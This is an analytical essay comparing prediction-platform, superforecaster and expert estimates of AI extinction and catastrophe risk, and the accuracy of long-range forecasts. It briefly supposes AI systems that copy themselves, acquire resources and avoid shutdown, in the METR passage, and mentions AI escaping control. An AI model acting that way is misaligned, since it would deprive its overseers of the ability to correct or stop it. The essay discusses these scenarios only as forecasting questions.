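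Zhang noted in comments from 2020 that Metaculus then accepted no forecast below 1%. More than half of the superforecasters in the tournament gave AI extinction less than 1%, so under that rule they would have had to enter 1%. The displayed median would then have been 1%, which would have placed a crowd made up entirely of superforecasters between the superforecasters' real median of 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

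The minimum has since fallen to 0.1%, which is too low to affect the medians for 2100 directly. Old forecasts of 1% that users never updated could still have some influence, though recency weighting reduces it. On Manifold, traders have little incentive to correct small probabilities that are too high. At a price of 1%, a trader who believes the real chance is 1 in 10,000 has to stake 99 mana to win 1, and hardly anyone would do that for an event in 2100.

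None of this explains the 35%. Minimum values and unfamiliar odds distort small probabilities the most, so they should have affected extinction forecasts more than catastrophe forecasts. Yet Metaculus is furthest above the other groups on catastrophe.

### Whether the crowd copies published figures

If platform forecasters took their numbers from surveys and tournaments, the crowd would be repeating existing opinions instead of adding new ones. This could also explain why its forecasts fall in the middle, because people who had seen both a low number and a high one might well choose something in between.

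Published figures circulate on the platforms. Manifold's *ML researchers' median probability of existential risk from AI* is a market on what the latest survey of researchers would show by June 2025, and its description includes the 5% median from the 2022 round. Yet at one reading, the market's expected answer was 23%. The 2023 round produced 5% again. A commenter said people weren't keen to bet there because the possible winnings were small relative to the mana they had to commit. The price is therefore weak evidence of what traders believed, but it shows that a prominent published number doesn't always move a market towards it.

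The timing also makes it less likely that Metaculus forecasters copied the tournament. In June 2022, before the tournament had produced any results, the Metaculus forecasts in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* already gave AI catastrophe a probability between those that superforecasters and experts later gave. By September 2023 the Metaculus figure had doubled. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in the meantime, as did the tournament's results and a new survey of researchers, so the rise can't be attributed to the published figures.

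Copying from older sources is harder to rule out. Metaculus users who follow the subject are likely to know Ord's 10% estimate in *The Precipice*, and at least one of the tournament's experts openly relied on that book. If experts and platform users both start from Ord's number, their forecasts are not independent, even if neither group copied the other.

Metaculus users with no strong opinion may also enter a number close to the community prediction. If so, 1,700 forecasts reflect fewer than 1,700 independent opinions. This habit would also help preserve early forecasters' views, including any distortion from the old 1% minimum. But it would not favour high or low answers in general, so it cannot explain why Metaculus is far above both tournament groups on one question and level with the superforecasters on another.

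### A different crowd for each question

A mixture of the tournament's two groups could produce the 2% for AI extinction, but not the 35%. It could produce the 1% for extinction from any cause only if most of the crowd thought like superforecasters or if many forecasts were exactly 1%. The implied 8.8% for AI catastrophe fits a mixture of the 2022 groups but not of the 2026 groups, whose experts gave a lower figure. A crowd's forecast can therefore stop falling between those of the two groups even if the crowd's forecast hasn't changed.

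Metaculus users can't earn points after extinction, which might explain why their forecast is so high for catastrophe and so low for extinction. Their forecast for extinction from any cause is about 3% of their forecast for catastrophe, compared with 11% for the superforecasters and 30% for the experts. Metaculus could probably still award points after a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, so users would have less reason to give low forecasts for one. At the superforecasters' ratio, the crowd's 35% for catastrophe would have implied about 3.9% for extinction, which is between the two groups' extinction forecasts.

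The AI questions do not fit this explanation. The crowd's forecast for extinction by AI is about 23% of its implied forecast for AI catastrophe, within the tournament groups' range of 18% to 25%. Users cannot collect points after extinction by AI either, yet their answers do not appear artificially low. The forecasters on that question may have been worried enough to give high answers despite the incentive, but then the result depends on who they were.

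Self-selection can explain every row if each question drew a different crowd, but an explanation that flexible could fit almost any set of figures. The general extinction question may have drawn many people with no special interest in AI, and lbiii's question mostly people who follow the subject. The catastrophe question must have attracted some who were more pessimistic than either tournament group.

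Metaculus could test whether self-selection explains the 35% forecast for catastrophe by publishing separate medians for the users who have answered all three questions. If those users put catastrophe between 9% and 20%, self-selection would be the likely cause. If they also put it at 35%, while still putting extinction at 1%, the cause would have to be how the same people think about the two events, or the rewards for forecasting them.

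## What accuracy on settled questions can show

The 2022 tournament included questions with early deadlines partly to find out whose judgement to trust on the later ones. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. (The total of 172 is larger than the 59 questions mentioned earlier, probably because the organisers counted each deadline separately.) *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in September 2025, reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well.

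### The first 38 answers

The settled questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. In its summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute reports that the most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

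Pooling forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing the right group. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which would put it near the 84th percentile. But it did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat one that predicted no change. Individual forecasters were less accurate than both rules. The institute points out that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

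AI was an exception because it progressed faster than nearly everyone expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
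| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Faster progress in language models explains all four results, so together they provide little more evidence than one would. On the Olympiad alone, the experts' probability was 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the four results had been independent, the experts' probability for the whole set would have been about 65 times the superforecasters'.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, and change came quickly in AI but slowly in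 climate technology.

The institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate on short-run questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations with the various risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was significant. A modest link is still possible, because 38 questions measure an individual's skill only roughly, and a rough measure makes any correlation look weaker than it is.

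### Faster progress and the risk of extinction

AI has kept improving since then, including at forecasting. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best AI system the institute had tested by then, and 0.081 for superforecasters. The Brier score is the average squared error of a set of forecasts, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. AI systems were improving by about 0.016 a year, and by extending past results in a straight line, the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, which suggests that the projection was about right or slightly slow.

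It might seem to follow that superforecasters have also underestimated the risk of extinction. But that risk depends on two separate judgements:

P(AI extinction) ≈ P(AI becomes powerful enough) × P(extinction, if it does)

Benchmark results are mainly evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive, not whether it would cause extinction. Forecasters who underestimated progress should raise their extinction estimates, because earlier arrival would leave less time to prepare and more of the century in which extinction could happen. But assuming AGI by 2070 had raised the superforecasters' median extinction estimate only from 0.38% to 1%, and a mathematics score provides little evidence about how dangerous powerful AI would be.

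Ezra Karger made a similar point in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published a year before the scores came out. Economists still disagree about why some countries grew rich in the past and how much the internet contributed to growth, even though they have all the data. Forecasting how AI will change an economy and how governments will respond is harder. He predicted muddled results and thought it "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of answers to show who was right.

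Some results would be stronger evidence about the risk. In the institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptics gave about a 1% chance that METR or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to about 1%, which would still be far below the concerned group's estimate.

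The missed forecasts about AI may reflect a general habit among superforecasters of expecting too little change. If the same habit produced their low risk estimates, those estimates deserve less trust. If so, the participants who forecast best should have been at least slightly more worried than the others, but no such pattern appeared in the tournament. That comparison used all 38 questions, however, and one limited to AI questions would be a better test.

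### Metaculus and Manifold on the same questions

*Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compares the two platforms on 64 yes-or-no questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. Using the same questions is fairer than comparing overall scores, because some questions are much easier than others. Averaged over the time each question was open on both sites, the Brier score was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold. Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64.

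The author worked for Metaculus and disclosed it. The choice of questions is a larger problem. The person running the bot picked them by personal preference, and most were about effective altruism or the war in Ukraine. All of them had started on Metaculus, where they attracted many more forecasters than on Manifold. One commenter thought that some of the Manifold markets had fewer than ten trades and were obviously mispriced. On AI extinction by 2100, Manifold has more participants, with 814 traders compared with 76 Metaculus forecasters, so Metaculus may not have the same advantage on that question.

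*Calibration City*, a broader comparison by wasabipesto, found a less clear result across 931 linked markets from Metaculus, Manifold and two real-money exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi led by a few percent overall, Metaculus did best on scientific topics, and Manifold ranked low. A month before closing, 62% of the markets were within 30 percentage points of the right answer.

Metaculus has done worse on AI than on other subjects. According to *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, its community prediction had a Brier score of 0.126 on all questions in March 2023 and 0.237 on those about AI. Giving every AI event a 36.5% chance, the average outcome across all of Metaculus, would have scored 0.232. The discontinued Metaculus Prediction did much better on AI, at 0.168. Metaculus disputed a claim that its AI forecasts were close to chance, arguing that the claim relied on a small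 subset of questions and that both the community prediction and the Metaculus Prediction clearly beat simple baselines. The March 2023 data included only 50 resolved AI questions, too few to settle the matter.

### How accuracy changes with distance

Forecasts on any single question generally get worse the further away the date is, as niplav found with data from Metaculus and an older site called PredictionBook. The pattern is less consistent across different questions. Charles Dillon analysed 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*. The average Brier score was 0.162 for events less than a year away and 0.140 for events more than five years away, so the long-range forecasts looked better. Dillon thinks this is probably because people had asked easier questions about the distant future. On Metaculus the score was 0.151 for forecasts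 less than a year ahead and about 0.17 for longer ones.

Both sites also overestimated how often events would happen, and this bias grew the further ahead they forecast. Metaculus was very well calibrated within a year, meaning that events given a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time, but its longer-range forecasts tended to be too high. Dillon suggests that people find it hard to give a low probability to something that sounds plausible and has years left to happen.

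To measure the bias, Dillon fitted a straight line to the PredictionBook data. For forecasts more than five years ahead, it was

corrected forecast = 0.859 × forecast − 0.109

Using the line as a correction would turn Metaculus's 35% for a catastrophe by 2100 into 19%, close to the tournament experts' 20%. It would also turn the 2% for AI extinction into minus 9%, which is impossible. Dillon warned against using the line this way, and it comes from individual users of another site. Still, the direction of the bias gives some reason to think that Metaculus's figure for catastrophe is too high.

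*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* reported the same bias on Manifold, where prices three days after a market opened were about eight percentage points too high on average. Thousands of New Year's resolutions, most of which failed, probably accounted for part of this. A reader then noticed that the analysis had selected markets using facts nobody could have known at the time, such as each market's eventual number of traders. The author decided to withdraw the post, so it is weak evidence.

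All of these records cover short periods compared with the time left until 2100. The tournament's settled questions came due within three years, while its forecasts for 2100 looked 78 years ahead. In early 2023, Metaculus had only eight questions with scorable forecasts from five years before they resolved. PredictionBook's records went back 13 years when Dillon collected them, so its longest scored forecast covered at most a sixth of those 78 years. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that a proper experiment on forecasts of ten years or more would take at least ten years to produce results. Without one, people argue for or against long-range forecasting by citing a few prophecies that came true or failed.

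The tournament's next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer will test forecasts made only eight years ahead, and they concern AI's progress rather than its dangers.

### Superforecasters or experts

Superforecasters have the best record of any group in this comparison, although it comes from shorter-range questions. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes them as the top 2% of the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, whose team beat the intelligence agencies' own analysts. They are used to finding out when their forecasts are wrong, and they have little personal stake in whether AI is dangerous.

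Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, develops this argument for biological risks, and puts the chance that the superforecasters are right and the experts wrong at about three in four. One of his reasons is that participants who disagreed about AI also disagreed about unrelated disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. The third of tournament participants who were most worried about AI gave such a catastrophe a 0.14% chance by 2100, and the least worried third gave it 0.01%. He infers that one side has a general bias. He thinks it is more likely to be the experts, because people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes might well choose to study them, while he sees no reason why people who are too optimistic would do well in forecasting contests.

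On the tournament's settled questions, a rule that always predicted no change beat individual forecasters. People can therefore do well in such contests by expecting little to happen, but the same expectation could be badly wrong over eighty years.

Clancy's other evidence is about experts' track records, and he admits it is thin. In one study, academics and superforecasters were equally good at predicting the effects of development programmes two to nine years later, but superforecasters were better at judging how uncertain to be. In another, experts estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their midpoint estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, and there was apparently one. But if the true average were 2.75, there would still be about a 24% chance of one attack or none, so the experts may not have been too pessimistic.

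The case for the experts is that they understand the technology. Karger told Luisa Rodriguez that a good record in ordinary times may be a poor guide if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier understand it. Experts were closer than superforecasters on all four AI results. They expected the largest AI training run by 2024 to cost about $65 million, while superforecasters expected $35 million. Before the deadline, Karger thought both figures would prove too low, the superforecasters' more so. Knowing how AI systems work should also help people imagine how one might escape control, which they cannot learn from past frequencies.

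However, the experts had months to explain those mechanisms to superforecasters, who remained unconvinced. Predicting extinction also requires judgements about governments, companies and how hard people are to kill, and machine learning specialists have no special authority on these subjects.

Suppose a reader accepts Clancy's three-to-one preference for superforecasters and applies it to AI. The combined estimate of extinction by 2100 would be

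0.75 × 0.38% + 0.25 × 3% ≈ 1.0%

Nearly three-quarters of that 1% comes from the experts, despite their smaller weight, so their view still matters unless a reader is very confident in the superforecasters. Karger objects to this kind of averaging because it assumes that the truth lies between the two groups' forecasts. Both forecasts could be too high, if people cannot tell a one-in-a-million chance from a 1% chance, or both could be too low.

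### What pooling can fix

The argument for trusting a platform crowd is that different people make different mistakes, many of which cancel out, so no single forecaster has to be especially good. The tournament's pooled median shows how large the benefit of pooling can be, and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that combining forecasts made both superforecasters and ordinary forecasters more accurate. Anyone who thinks Metaculus is wrong can also sign up and say so, which is harder to do with a panel of 30 people.

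Pooling cannot remove mistakes that everyone shares. If each person's error has variance σ² and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten people's forecasts reduces the variance to 37% of one person's, averaging 76 reduces it to 31%, and averaging 1,700 reduces it to just over 30%. After the first few dozen, adding more forecasters helps very little unless they think differently from the rest. A median behaves similarly.

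Forecasters probably share much of their error on AI. Both tournament groups underestimated progress on all four tests, so no weighted average of their forecasts would have been right. Metaculus users who read the same arguments and can see the same community prediction are likely to share mistakes about extinction too. Combining many forecasts therefore limits the influence of eccentric individuals but does little to correct a misconception shared by everyone interested enough to answer.

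### The case for ignoring all the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these probabilities. They reissued their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, in October 2026 because such figures had become so prominent in public debate. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, everybody would ask for evidence. They see three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic.

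One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases, known as a reference class. An insurer, for example, can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers. Even unusual political events have rough equivalents. Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. For human extinction from AI, people have suggested reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

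A forecaster could also calculate the risk from a reliable theory. This works fairly well for asteroids, because their motion follows known physical laws. No comparable theory predicts how AI, companies and governments will interact over a century.

The remaining way is personal judgement, which requires the sceptic to trust the forecaster. A good record on similar questions would normally justify that trust, but the scored records end many decades before 2100. The problem is worse because the tournament's more accurate forecasters did not favour any particular level of risk.

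The essay's conclusion is mainly political. A government that restricts the release of AI models, for example, burdens companies and users, and it owes them a justification that is not based on a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to the forecasts as research, and they accept that private decision-makers may find them useful.

Karger replies that policymakers already rely on forecasts. Whether a legislature holds hearings on extinction from AI or ignores the subject, it has assumed something about whether the risk is large enough to deserve its time. Publishing estimates lets others see and challenge these assumptions. Economists have surveyed professional forecasters about inflation and growth since the 1960s for similar reasons, though they can check an inflation forecast within a year or so. Karger's argument is a good one for collecting extinction forecasts, but it doesn't address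 the complaint that they lack a sound basis.

The forecasts can still be useful without being accurate, because they show which decisions depend on them. Clancy asked whether faster scientific progress is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics. When he left out the possibility of extinction, the answer was yes with either the superforecasters' or the experts' forecasts, so their disagreement didn't affect the decision. When he included extinction, the answer depended on how much the long-term future is worth. With the experts' forecasts, faster science became harmful if that future was worth more than about 100 to 500 years of humanity's present welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, the threshold was 20,000 to 100,000 years. A government needs to know where it is ignorant before it acts, although Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly respond that this comparison tells it nothing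 more.

Harford shares many of their doubts and wonders whether exchanging probabilities of doom is a way to avoid serious conversations about AI. Even a correct forecast can leave out what matters. He describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether mainframes or laptops and game consoles would meet it.

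He is more hopeful about forecasts of smaller harms, such as those the AI Risks Outlook collects. If AI starts causing accidents that kill a thousand people or cost a billion pounds, forecasts can be checked against them, and enough such accidents will form a reference class. Karger and colleagues had similarly proposed in 2022 that tournaments on existential risk should hold forecasters accountable for short-term accuracy.

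Scoring forecasts of smaller harms would answer part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, but forecasters would still need a model connecting those harms to much larger ones. A thousand deaths from a faulty medical system might reveal little about an AI that resists human control. In the institute's 2026 panel, superforecasters gave a slightly higher probability than experts did to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, but less than half the experts' probability to an AI catastrophe. If the smaller event happens, the superforecasters will score slightly better on that question, but the result won't show which group was right about the catastrophe.
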